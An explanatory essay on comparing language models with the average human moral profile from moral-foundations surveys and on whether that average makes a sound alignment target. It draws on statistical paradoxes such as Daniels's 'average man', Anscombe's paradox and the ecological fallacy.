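# The average human moral profile as a target for AI, and why it may match no actual person

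## What the average moral profile is and how AI research uses it

Psychologists study people's moral outlooks with questionnaires in which respondents rate a set of statements or actions. A person's list of ratings is their moral profile, and a group's mean profile lists its average rating for each item. AI researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the models' answers with the human mean profile. A few people also propose the mean profile as an alignment target, meaning a description of the behaviour that developers should train or test a system to match.

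*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) makes a typical comparison between six openly downloadable models and 1,282 Norwegians from a 2021 web panel, using a Norwegian moral questionnaire. The questionnaire has 30 scored items, six for each of five areas of moral concern. Each item is rated from 1 to 6, so the total for each area lies between 6 and 36. The Norwegians averaged 26.7 on care, 27.0 on fairness, 21.6 on loyalty, 22.0 on authority and 20.0 on purity. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, and was close to the human means on the other three.

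Andersen and Dichas then reduced each model's five totals to one number, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the Norwegian mean. This measure gives less weight to differences in directions where the respondents themselves vary a lot, and a lower score counts as more human-like. Gemma 4 scored 3.65 and the Chinese model Qwen3-14B scored 6.26. When they told the models to answer as an adult Norwegian with a moderate moral outlook typical of the population, the scores fell to 2.05 and 2.37.

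Because of how the measure works, the respondents' own squared distances from their mean across the five totals average almost exactly 5. Gemma 4 was therefore already nearer to the Norwegian mean than Norwegians are on average, even though its care and fairness totals were at least one and a half standard deviations too high. Three of the six models failed an attention check of two control items with an obvious answer, and one of these models gave much the same digit to most items regardless of their content. The totals of all three still fell near the human means, so a model can land close to the average without responding to the content of the questions.

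### How researchers measure a moral profile

The Norwegian questionnaire is a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which the psychologist Jesse Graham and colleagues developed around 2011. It is based on Moral Foundations Theory, the view that moral judgments come from a few intuitive concerns. In one half, people rate how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with moral statements.

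Critics found that this first version suited Western, educated populations better than others, and that its single fairness score combined different ideas of a just distribution. Mohammad Atari and colleagues responded in 2023 with a second version, the MFQ-2, after studies in 25 populations (Aksoy, 2024, *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*). It has 36 new items, each rated from 1 to 5, and splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they earn), for six foundations in all.

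Studies often use two other instruments. The Moral Foundations Vignettes are short scenes, in each of which someone breaks one kind of moral rule. In one, a student copies a classmate's answer sheet. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is. The World Values Survey, a large international poll, includes 19 items on which people rate actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

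These instruments measure slightly different things. Endorsing loyalty in the abstract is different from condemning the joking employee. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models gave conflicting answers to the two kinds of question. Any mean profile is therefore the mean on a particular instrument in a particular sample.

The arithmetic is the same in every case. Suppose $n$ people answer $k$ questions, and write $x_{ij}$ for person $i$'s score on question $j$. The mean profile is the list $m = (m_1, \dots, m_k)$, where

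$$m_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}.$$

If a model scores $a_j$ on question $j$, the simplest measure of its gap from the mean profile is the average absolute difference:

$$G = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} |a_j - m_j|.$$

Each $m_j$ depends only on the answers to one question, so the average profile doesn't reflect which answers came from the same person. This causes much of the trouble with averages.

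Researchers vary the second formula more than the first. Some keep the plus and minus signs, which shows which way a model leans but lets errors cancel. For example, a model that is one point too severe on one vignette and one point too lenient on the next has an average gap of zero. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead compared each model with thousands of individual respondents, one at a time, and looked at the pattern of high and low ratings rather than their absolute level. All 20 models, ten of them Chinese, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

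### What recent studies did with the average

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour in each of 116 vignettes was, from 0 to 4. He subtracted the average human rating of each vignette from each model's rating, then averaged the differences for each company and each moral foundation. The human ratings came from an earlier survey that he describes as nationally representative of Americans. Overall, the models ranked the foundations roughly as people did, but they tended to judge violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the human average, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The widest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially lenient. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human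 baseline than the smaller ones.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, treated the average more like a person than a set of reference values. They tested whether the same changes in a dilemma sway people and models. Their 132 participants read 20 dilemmas, each in one of four versions: a plain one, one that spelled out the good results of breaking a moral rule, one that vividly described the victims' suffering, and one in which the people at risk were the reader's own family or friends. For each version, the researchers calculated the share of participants who chose to break the rule, and they treated these shares as the answers of a single "survey respondent".

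This composite respondent's probability of breaking the rule was 0.568 in the plain versions. It rose by 0.122 when the people at risk were close to the reader, by 0.105 with vivid suffering and by 0.083 with explicit good results. For most of the 22 models, explicit good results had the largest effect. Among the six models in the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini matched the composite most often on the plain dilemmas, in 65% of cases.

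The composite is convenient, but it differs from an individual respondent. For a model, a value of 0.5 means that its choice varied from run to run, whereas for the humans it means that half chose one action and half the other. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so the rise of 0.122 from the plain version to the family version is a difference between groups of people and doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Sauter and Schirmer still found the shifts when they used a statistical model that allows for differences between participants. They also caution that 86% of the sample was European and most of it young.

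*LLM Ethics Benchmark* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) presents the human average in a third way, as a row alongside the models in its results table. It scores models on the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire. For each foundation, it takes the average absolute gap between the model's answers and the human mean answers, divides it by 5 and subtracts the result from 1. The published scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

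| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 95.2 | 93.7 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.1 | 94.3 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 86.7 | 84.2 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 68.5 |

By this formula, the human mean would score 100 on every measure, so the human row must represent something else. Jiao and colleagues do not explain how they computed it. It may show how close individual people typically come to the mean. If so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than people typically do on care and fairness because it was closer to the human mean.

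### Description, yardstick and target

The same list of numbers has three different uses. The first is to describe a group, for example by reporting that these Norwegians scored higher on care than on purity. Such a statement can be true and useful even if no single Norwegian has the average scores, just as a country's average household size is informative although no household has 2.3 members.

Most papers in this area use the mean profile as a fixed reference point for measuring models. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) is explicitly a framework for evaluation, not a training method. It averages World Values Survey answers by country and topic, calls the result "ground truth", and correlates the scores of 20 models with it. The best models reached a correlation of about 0.90, but the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. The mean profile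 can serve as a reference point without being an ideal, but it depends on every choice made in the averaging. For example, *EvalMORAAL* codes "don't know" and refusals as zero, the midpoint of its scale, so people who gave no opinion are counted as moderates.

A good score on a benchmark also shows less than it may seem to. Kierans and colleagues distinguish predicting the judgments a population would make from correctly deriving a judgment from moral principles. A model could do either task well and the other badly. They single out the *LLM Ethics Benchmark* for defining moral reasoning as the second task but measuring the first.

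When the average is used as a target, developers want the model to match it. Few papers defend this. The clearest statement comes from outside the research literature, in Tucker Carlson's interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's aim that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view". The transcript from The Singju Post (2025) shows that he had hedged a moment earlier ("I don't want to say average"). He also said that OpenAI wrote a set of rules after consulting hundreds of moral philosophers, and that he or the board could overrule them, a procedure that involves no averaging.

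Something closer to a working target appears in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), an experiment on the allocation of donor organs. The researchers trained language models further on 3,960 examples of human decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and the models became better at predicting the decisions of that same population. Here the pooled answers of a group did shape the model. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, can blend views too, though less openly.)

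Researchers can easily start treating a baseline as a target without meaning to. Kirgis writes that most models "overvalue" liberal foundations relative to his baseline, and that larger models' drift away from it may be concerning. Both remarks make full sense only if models ought to match the baseline. He also asks whether a perfect match with a human baseline is the goal, and leaves the question open. A benchmark that ranks models by closeness to the mean in effect makes matching it the goal, since developers try to raise their scores.

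### Three complaints

Critics of the average moral profile tend to combine several objections. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asks whether AI systems represent human values or are "merely averaging across them". A reader could take "merely" to mean at least three different objections, which need different arguments.

One factual claim is that the average is unrepresentative, meaning that it is not close to the profiles real people hold, by some stated measure of closeness. Testing this requires individuals' answers, not just the means, because a mean can hide wide disagreement. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people judged someone who always pays off debts before buying food for their children. The mean rating of −0.32 suggests near indifference, but the standard deviation was 2.34, so many people were far from indifferent.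 The mean of a whole profile can also be unrepresentative. Haslett and colleagues found that their Chinese participants' mean answers on the MFQ-2 resembled those of individual Americans slightly more than those of individual Chinese people.

A second complaint is that the average is incoherent, meaning that nobody could hold all its positions at once without breaking the logical or numerical links between the questions. Survey data alone cannot settle this, so the argument has to start from those links and the rule that combines people's answers.

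The remaining complaint is that using the average may be unfair to people with minority views. Carlson raised this in the interview when he asked whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that was as opposed to gay marriage as Carlson said most Africans are. Altman replied that users should be free to hold different moral views, which supports leaving room for disagreement but doesn't justify using the average. Whether using the average is unfair depends on what people in the minority are owed in a shared system, which can't be determined by measuring how far their views are from the average.

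Each complaint can apply when the others do not. Suppose half of a population rates euthanasia 1 on the ten-point scale and the other half rates it 10. The mean of 5.5 represents no one, since it is 4.5 points from every answer, but a single rating cannot be inconsistent with itself, and both groups are equally far from it. Now suppose ninety people out of a hundred answer 9 and ten answer 1. The mean of 8.2 is coherent and close to nearly everyone's answer, but the ten dissenters may still object if everyone must use a system whose rating is 7.2 points from theirs.

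Incoherence can also occur on its own, at least when yes-or-no judgments are combined by majority vote. Three people can each answer three linked questions consistently while the majority answers contradict one another, which philosophers call a discursive dilemma. In the standard case, every vote counts the same and the majority agrees with each person on two of the three questions.

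## How a summary of everyone can match no one

The US Air Force had to ask whether an average resembles any real person long before AI researchers did, because it designed clothing and cockpits for its crews. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) examined the body measurements of 4,063 airmen from a 1950 survey. He picked ten measurements that matter for clothing and found that none of the men were about average on all ten.

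Daniels admitted that any definition of "about average" is arbitrary. He counted a man as about average on a measurement if he fell within roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the mean (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). This band covered the middle 25 to 30% of the men, and on most measurements it was at least as wide as a full clothing size. He rounded its limits to whole centimetres, which usually widened it a little. He then discarded everyone outside the band for height, then any remaining men outside the band for chest circumference, and so on through the other measurements.

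| Measurement | Men about average on this one | Men still left | Men expected if the measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
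| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

The first three columns come from Daniels. The last is calculated from his counts by multiplying together the shares of men who were average on each measurement so far.

Even the two men who remained after nine steps were not average in every measurement. Daniels looked at 100 measurements of one of them and found only 62 within the middle 40% of the population, with 29 below and 9 above. He concluded that designers should work from the range of bodies they have to fit. A doorway high enough for a man of 6 feet 1 inch, for example, lets 95% of airmen through without stooping.

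### The arithmetic of being average at everything

Daniels's result needs no special facts about bodies. If a trait follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), about 23.6% of people are within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. If $d$ traits are unrelated to one another, the chance of being that close to the mean on all of them is

$$P = 0.236^d.$$

For the six moral foundations of the MFQ-2, this comes to about 1.7 people in 10,000. For ten traits, it is about 5 in 10 million. These figures depend heavily on the width of the band, but the band would have to extend 1.6 standard deviations either side of the mean for half the population to fall inside it on all of six unrelated traits. A band that wide includes 89% of people on each trait, so calling them "average" would mean little.

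Real traits are related, which raises the chance that someone is average on all of them. Tall men tend to have long arms, so a man of average height is more likely than others to have an average sleeve length. In Daniels's third step, 3.5% of the airmen were average in height, chest and sleeve length, compared with the roughly 2.0% expected if the three were unrelated. By the ninth step, about forty times as many men were left as would be expected if the measurements were unrelated, but that was still only two men.

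Scores on different moral foundations are correlated too. In *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations*, Skalski‐Bednarz, Toussaint and colleagues (2025) gave the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 927 Canadians and found correlations of 0.16 to 0.67 between the five foundations. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.) If scores followed a bell curve with those correlations, about 17 people in 10,000, or one in 600, would be within the band on all five foundations, compared with 7 in 10,000 if the foundations were unrelated.

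That figure may be too high, because moral scores only roughly follow a bell curve. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, looked at MFQ-2 scores from about 2,500 people in the US and UK. On every foundation except care, fewer people scored near the mean than they would in a bell curve. Equality scores in the US sample were spread almost evenly along the scale. If scores were spread perfectly evenly, only 17% of people would be within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean.

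Care scores instead clustered near the top of the scale and purity scores near the bottom, so the most common score on each was some way from the mean. In the US sample, the mean for purity was 2.26 on a 1-to-5 scale, but the most common score was close to 1. For these two foundations, the mean is a poor guide to the usual score even before anyone combines it with the means for the other foundations.

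### Why the mean may still be the best single profile

Daniels's count is a weaker objection to averages than it first appears, because any profile defined this narrowly is rare. If the six foundations are normally distributed and unrelated, about 9 people in a million fall within a band of the same width centered one standard deviation above the mean on all six. Roughly eighteen times as many are near the mean on all six, because in a normal distribution a band around the mean contains more people than a band of the same width anywhere else. So a critic can't reject the mean profile merely because almost nobody has it.

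It makes more sense to ask how far the mean is from people in general. Suppose that every trait is measured in standard deviations, and that $X$ is one person's list of $d$ scores, counted from the mean. The squared distance from the mean is the sum of the $d$ squared scores. Each of these averages 1, so the total averages $d$, and a typical person is about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean. Now take a second person, $Y$, chosen independently. On each trait the difference between the two has a variance of $1 + 1 = 2$, so the squared distance between them averages $2d$:

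$$\|X\| \approx \sqrt{d}, \qquad \|X - Y\| \approx \sqrt{2d}.$$

For six foundations, your profile is typically about 2.4 from the mean profile and about 3.5 from another person's. For the 36 separate items of the MFQ-2, these distances would be 6 and 8.5 if the items were unrelated. In both cases, the other person's profile is about 40% further from yours than the mean is.

When many traits are normally distributed and unrelated, nearly everyone is close to these typical distances. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) proves this for the distance between two people. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) repeats an example with 100 traits, where just over 84% of points are between 9 and 11 units from the mean and more than 99% between 8 and 12. Correlation between traits weakens the pattern but doesn't remove it. *Experiments with Random Projection* (2013) explains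 that the typical squared distance from the mean is still the sum of the traits' variances, although individual distances may vary more around it.

If developers must pick one moral profile for everybody, there is a serious case for using the mean as the alignment target. It is more representative than the profile of a person picked at random, and no other single list of scores has a smaller average squared distance from the population.

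A real person can still come close to matching the average profile. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems that generate images and other data, points out that the squared distance between two data points is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the mean. Someone a little more central than others is therefore a little closer to everybody, and tends to be the nearest neighbour of many people. If the most central people were removed, the next most central would take their place. Anyone who wants a target that somebody actually holds can therefore look for a central person, though that person will be farther from others, on average, than the mean is.

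The same arithmetic shows how odd the mean profile is. With six unrelated normal traits, only about 1.4% of people have a total distance from the mean of less than 1. With 100 traits, practically nobody does, and most people are at roughly the same distance from the mean. The mean profile lacks the few unusually strong or weak concerns that an ordinary person has. In the Norwegian comparison, a model that scores close to 0 is therefore less like a typical Norwegian than one that scores 5, the respondents' own average, even though the first model would be nearer to most people than they are to one another.

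### Opposed camps

The defence is much weaker when a population is divided. In any population, the average squared distance between two randomly chosen people's scores is exactly twice the average squared distance from a person's scores to the mean. This holds even when the population is split into two hostile camps, so the mean's advantage on this measure is not evidence that anyone is near it.

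Suppose half of a population averages 4 out of 5 on care, equality and proportionality, and 2 on loyalty, authority and purity. The other half has the reverse pattern. Within each half, scores on each foundation vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.4. The mean profile for the whole population is 3 on all six foundations.

Every member of the population is then roughly 2.6 points from the mean. Two members of the same camp are about 1.4 points apart, and two members of opposite camps about 5.1. The average squared distance from a member to the mean is still exactly half that between two randomly chosen members, because the large gaps between camps dominate the second average. But about a third of the population is within 1.5 points of a typical person, while almost nobody is that close to the mean. A system built to match the mean would sound lukewarm to both camps and would also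 hide their existence. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a single moderate answer can conceal clusters of judgments "grounded in incompatible values".

A population divided into two camps can still have many people in the middle. If two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, the combined distribution dips in the middle only when the groups' means are more than two of those standard deviations apart. When the means are closer, the groups overlap so much that the overall mean is still the most common score.

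Small gaps can add up across traits, though. If two camps differ by 1.5 standard deviations on each of six unrelated foundations, no single foundation will show a dip between them, so a researcher who looks at one foundation at a time might wrongly conclude that most people are moderates. But the camps' centres are $1.5\sqrt{6}$, or about 3.7, standard deviations apart, and the mean profile is only 37% as common as the profile at the centre of either camp.

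### Do real moral profiles form clusters?

Some individual moral questions split people into camps. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* reports an experiment in which participants judged the same action in six versions of a case, which differed in how many people wanted to do the same thing. The action was acceptable to 55% of participants in every version and unacceptable to 18% in every version. The other 27% changed their answer depending on the version. If everyone in that 27% went from accepting the action to rejecting it, average acceptance would fall from 82% to 55%. People in general would seem to have become stricter, even though 73% of them had not changed their answer.

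Several studies have grouped people by their whole moral profile. *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* (Dolan, 2025) describes one in which Pedro Costa and Paulo Moreira gave the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 425 Portuguese adults and sorted them by their pattern of answers. About 38% were "Individuators", who scored high on care and fairness but low on loyalty, authority and purity. Another 26% were "High Moralists", who scored high on all five, and 20% were "Low Moralists", who scored below average on all five. The participants had recruited one another and 301 were women, so these percentages may not hold for Portugal as a whole.

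Skalski‐Bednarz and colleagues also found three groups among their 927 Canadians: 185 high moralists (20%), 476 individuators (51%) and 266 "neutrals" (29%), who scored lowest throughout. On a scale from 1 to 6, the groups' means for care were 5.40, 5.24 and 2.99. The overall mean of 4.63 falls between the neutrals' mean and those of the other two groups, so it seems to describe nobody.

Groups that far apart would give an overall standard deviation of at least 1.04 for care, but the paper reports 0.58. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, possibly the gap between the groups. The correlations used above come from the same paper, so they also deserve some caution.

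*Understanding Libertarian Morality* used a larger sample of 3,094 people and added questions about liberty. It also sorted people into three groups, which partly matched their politics. Liberals made up 74% of one group and libertarians 60% of another. In the third, conservatives were the largest share at 44%, and concern was spread more evenly across the foundations.

The same paper compared people by self-chosen political label. Libertarians scored 1.57 standard deviations below conservatives on purity, less than the two needed to produce a dip between equal groups. On economic liberty, libertarians scored 2.56 standard deviations above liberals, which is enough, although conservatives scored in between and would fill part of the gap.

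Finding groups in the data is weaker evidence than it seems that people fall into distinct types. Skalski‐Bednarz and colleagues used latent profile analysis, which describes the data as a mixture of several bell-shaped groups and estimates each person's chance of belonging to each one. This method may need two or three groups to fit a single lopsided distribution, and the scores for care and purity are lopsided. The groups also overlapped, and people had, on average, an estimated 76 to 85% chance of belonging to the group they were assigned to.

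The number of groups also varies between studies. Earlier work in New Zealand and the United States found four, including "moderates" with middling scores on every foundation, and a study of American students' views on social issues found six. This evidence clearly shows that people have different kinds of moral profile, which a single list of means conceals. But the studies don't establish that the middle is empty, since the moderates are real people fairly near it. An empty middle is more plausible for particular disputes, such as economic liberty, than for moral outlooks as a whole.

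### Yes-or-no questions

Many moral questions put to an AI system need a definite answer. If 60% of people say that an action is permissible, the average is 0.6, but a system that has to act must treat the action as either permissible or not. An obvious target is the question-by-question majority, the more popular answer to each question. The resulting list of answers has the fewest total disagreements with people's individual answers, much as the mean has the smallest total squared distance from them, but it can still differ from every individual's list.

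Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied this problem in elections. Their simplest case has three voters, who each choose a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R) for president, senator and representative. One votes DDR, one DRD and one RDD. Democrats win every office by two votes to one, so the outcome is DDD, a combination no one voted for.

Unlike the outcome of a discursive dilemma, DDD is consistent, because the three offices are logically independent. It is also a decent compromise because, like the mean, it is closer to each voter than the voters are to one another. Each voter agrees with DDD on two of the three offices, but any two voters agree with each other on only one.

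With more offices, the winning combination can even be the opposite of the most common ballot. Suppose that in an election for four offices, two voters choose DDDR, two DDRD, two DRDD, two RDDD and three RRRR. Democrats win every office by six votes to five, although nobody voted for DDDD and the most common ballot was RRRR.

Brams and colleagues found a real example in the ballots that about 1.8 million people cast in Los Angeles County in November 1990. The ballot had 28 statewide propositions, on subjects from child care to law enforcement, and 11 of them won a majority in the county. No one who voted on all 28 sided with the county majority on every one.

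The researchers pointed out that this is less remarkable than it sounds. There are $2^{28}$, or about 268.4 million, ways to vote yes or no on 28 propositions, so with fewer than 2 million voters, more than 99% of those combinations must go unused. As with Daniels's airmen, when a list is long enough, almost every exact combination is missing from the population.

A smaller case from the same election is better evidence, because the number of possible combinations can't explain the result. Three of the propositions were environmental bond issues, which allow only eight combinations of yes and no. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, but fewer than 6% of voters had chosen it, and it ranked fifth of the eight. Yes to all three had 26% and no to all three had 25%. The two largest groups each had a consistent view of environmental spending, but the question-by-question majority produced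 a mixture that few people wanted.

### When most people disagree with most of the outcome

A list that nobody chose may still suit people well, as DDD does. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a worse case in 1976, where more than half of the voters disagree with the majority outcome on more than half of the issues. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters and three unrelated issues.

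| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues on which the voter agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Voter 3 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Voter 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Voter 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | |

Yes wins each issue by three votes to two, but three of the five voters disagree with the outcome on two of the three issues. If the voters had to choose between yes on everything and no on everything, no would therefore win by three votes to two.

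The paradox arises because question-by-question voting counts agreements regardless of who has them. The majority list has 9 agreements out of a possible 15, and its opposite has 6, but voters 4 and 5 account for six of the nine. Changing the answer to issue 3 from yes to no lowers total agreement only from 9 to 8, but doubles the number of voters who agree with most of the list from two to four. Voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 now each agree with two of the three answers, while voter 3 agrees with none. Whether the new list is more representative depends on whether one counts total agreements or the people who agree with most of the list.

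The mathematician Carl Wagner showed that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side's share of the vote, averaged over all the issues, is at least three-quarters. This condition is known as the rule of three-fourths.

The proof is a matter of counting. Let there be $n$ voters and $t$ issues, so that there are $nt$ individual answers. In a case of the paradox, more than $n/2$ voters each disagree with the outcome on more than $t/2$ issues. The total number of disagreements is therefore greater than

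$$\frac{n}{2} \times \frac{t}{2} = \frac{nt}{4}.$$

If the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the votes, no more than a quarter of all answers can differ from the majority's, so most voters can't be outvoted on most questions. In the five-voter example the winning side averages only 60%, so this rule doesn't apply.

Wagner later generalised the rule, as *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) recounts. To prevent a proportion $\alpha$ of voters from disagreeing with the outcome on most issues, the average majority must be at least $1 - \alpha/2$. Setting $\alpha$ to one half gives the original three-quarters. The requirement is much stricter when the aim is to protect minorities. To guarantee that fewer than a tenth of voters disagree with the outcome on most issues, the average majority must be at least 95%.

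*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) describes a second safe condition. The paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41.4% of the issues. Without some such condition, the paradox is possible unless the number of voters or issues is small, though that doesn't mean it is common. Neither condition is necessary, so a population that fails both may still avoid the paradox.

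Whether the paradox can arise for a moral target depends heavily on which questions are on the list. Questions with near-unanimous answers, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, can raise the average majority enough to rule out the paradox, but they do little to settle the disputes for which people might want a target. A developer could satisfy the three-fourths rule by adding easy questions, even if most people still disagreed with the majority on most of the contested ones.

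All of this treats every question as equally important, which few people do. Someone may care more about abortion than about the rest of a questionnaire combined. Baharav and colleagues extended the three-fourths rule to voters who give issues different weights, so that it applies to the average weighted majority. But an acceptable compromise is harder to find when voters disagree about the weights. If everyone shares the same weights, there is always a list that does not lose a vote against its opposite and that agrees with the majority answers on more than half of the total weight. The researchers constructed cases with just two sets of weights among the voters in which every list that does not lose to its opposite is very far from the majority's answers.

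## Why patterns in group averages may not hold within individuals

A mean profile can be close to most people's answers and still mislead anyone who uses it to work out which values go together. Even if countries with high average scores for loyalty also tend to have high average scores for fairness, people who care more about loyalty may not care more about fairness. The ecological fallacy is the mistaken assumption that two variables are related across individuals in the same way as they are across groups. (*What can ecological studies tell us about death?* quotes a similar definition from Gail and Benichou.) "Ecological" here describes data about areas or groups.

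Daniels's study of airmen looked at how close the mean is to real people. The ecological fallacy can happen even when the mean describes a group fairly well, because it concerns relations between traits. In the invented scores below, on a scale from 1 to 10, one person in each country is exactly average on both values.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Country mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, loyalty | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
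| Country A, fairness | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Country B, loyalty | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Country B, fairness | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Country C, loyalty | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Country C, fairness | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Mean loyalty and mean fairness rise together across the countries, with a correlation of +1. Within each country, people who score higher on one value score lower on the other, with a correlation of −1. The correlation across all nine people is −0.8. A researcher who had only the means would expect someone with a loyalty score of 9 to score about 9 on fairness, but the only person with that loyalty score has a fairness score of 3.

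The three correlations are connected. Write $r$ for the correlation across all individuals, $r_b$ for the correlation between country means, and $r_w$ for the correlation within countries. Let $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ be the shares of the variance in each trait that come from differences between countries. Then

$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y \, r_b + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w.$$

In the example, countries account for a tenth of the variance in each value, so $r = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$. When most moral disagreement is between people in the same country, the correlation across individuals depends almost entirely on the within-country correlation $r_w$, which can't be calculated from the country means.

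### Robinson's census figures

Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used an equivalent equation to criticise a common practice in sociology. Researchers studying individuals often had figures only for cities, counties or states, so they used correlations between those figures instead. Robinson tested this practice on the 1930 US census, which let him calculate the correlations both for individuals and for areas, using data on about 97 million people aged ten and over.

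| | Individuals | 48 states | Nine large divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth and illiteracy | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black and illiteracy | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the US. But states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Someone with only the state figures might have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than people born in the US. The state figures showed the correct direction of the relationship between race and illiteracy, but they made a weak relationship look strong.

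Percentages for an area depend only on its totals. In New England, 76,000 residents aged ten and over were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals would be the same whether none of the Black residents were illiterate or all of them were. The true number was 4,000, which Robinson could find only by looking at the people who were both Black and illiterate. Similarly, a country's mean scores for loyalty and fairness don't show whether the people who score high on one also score high on the other.

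Both correlations were also stronger for the nine divisions than for the 48 states. Robinson argued that this usually happens when small areas are merged into larger ones. A correlation between two moral values may therefore look stronger across world regions than across countries, even though the people and their answers are the same.

Robinson's conclusion that group correlations cannot substitute for individual ones was a little too broad. A few years later, Goodman identified conditions under which researchers can avoid the fallacy, as *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* recounts. Roughly, his method works if people of a given kind behave alike wherever they live. The census example does not meet that condition, because native-born people were much more literate in some states than in others. Group averages alone rarely show whether the condition holds.

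### Values and attitudes across countries

Similar reversals appear in research on attitudes. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, re-examined a study in which Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared nations on wealth, religion and well-being. More religious nations tended to have lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.50. Kuppens and Pollet contrast this with reviews of studies of individuals, which found that more religious people tended to have better mental health and less depression. These outcomes are related to life satisfaction but aren't the same thing, so the comparison is loose.

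The study's main result gives a cleaner test because the same survey provided data on both nations and individuals. People in richer nations were less likely to find meaning in their lives. But when Kuppens and Pollet added each person's own income to the analysis, they found that richer individuals reported slightly more meaning. These findings are compatible because rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides their residents' incomes, and the original study attributed much of the national pattern to religion.

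Greater religiosity was associated with more reported meaning in life, both across nations and across individuals.

*Cultural values* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2017) found closer agreement. It used answers from 157,583 people in 51 countries to study how values relate to people's ratings of their own health. The World Values Survey uses ten questions to place each respondent on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and national pride, to secular ones. The other runs from concern with physical and economic security to "self-expression", which includes trust, tolerance and political activism.

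After allowing for differences such as age and education, the researchers found that a one-point move towards secular values went with health ratings 0.140 points lower within countries, on average, and 0.143 points lower between them. A one-point move towards self-expression went with ratings 0.178 points higher within countries and 0.239 points higher between them. Someone with only the national averages would have got the directions right and the sizes roughly right, but it took individual data to establish that. Because the study relates values to health rather than to each other, it doesn't settle whether two moral values go together in the same way at both levels.

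Patterns across nations can be unreliable even when they are used only to describe nations. Neighbouring countries share much of their history, so fifty countries don't provide fifty independent pieces of evidence. Kuppens and Pollet give the example of a reported link between a country's age and its environmental performance. When they accounted for each country's region, the estimated effect fell by 54% and was no longer statistically significant.

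### How many people show the average pattern?

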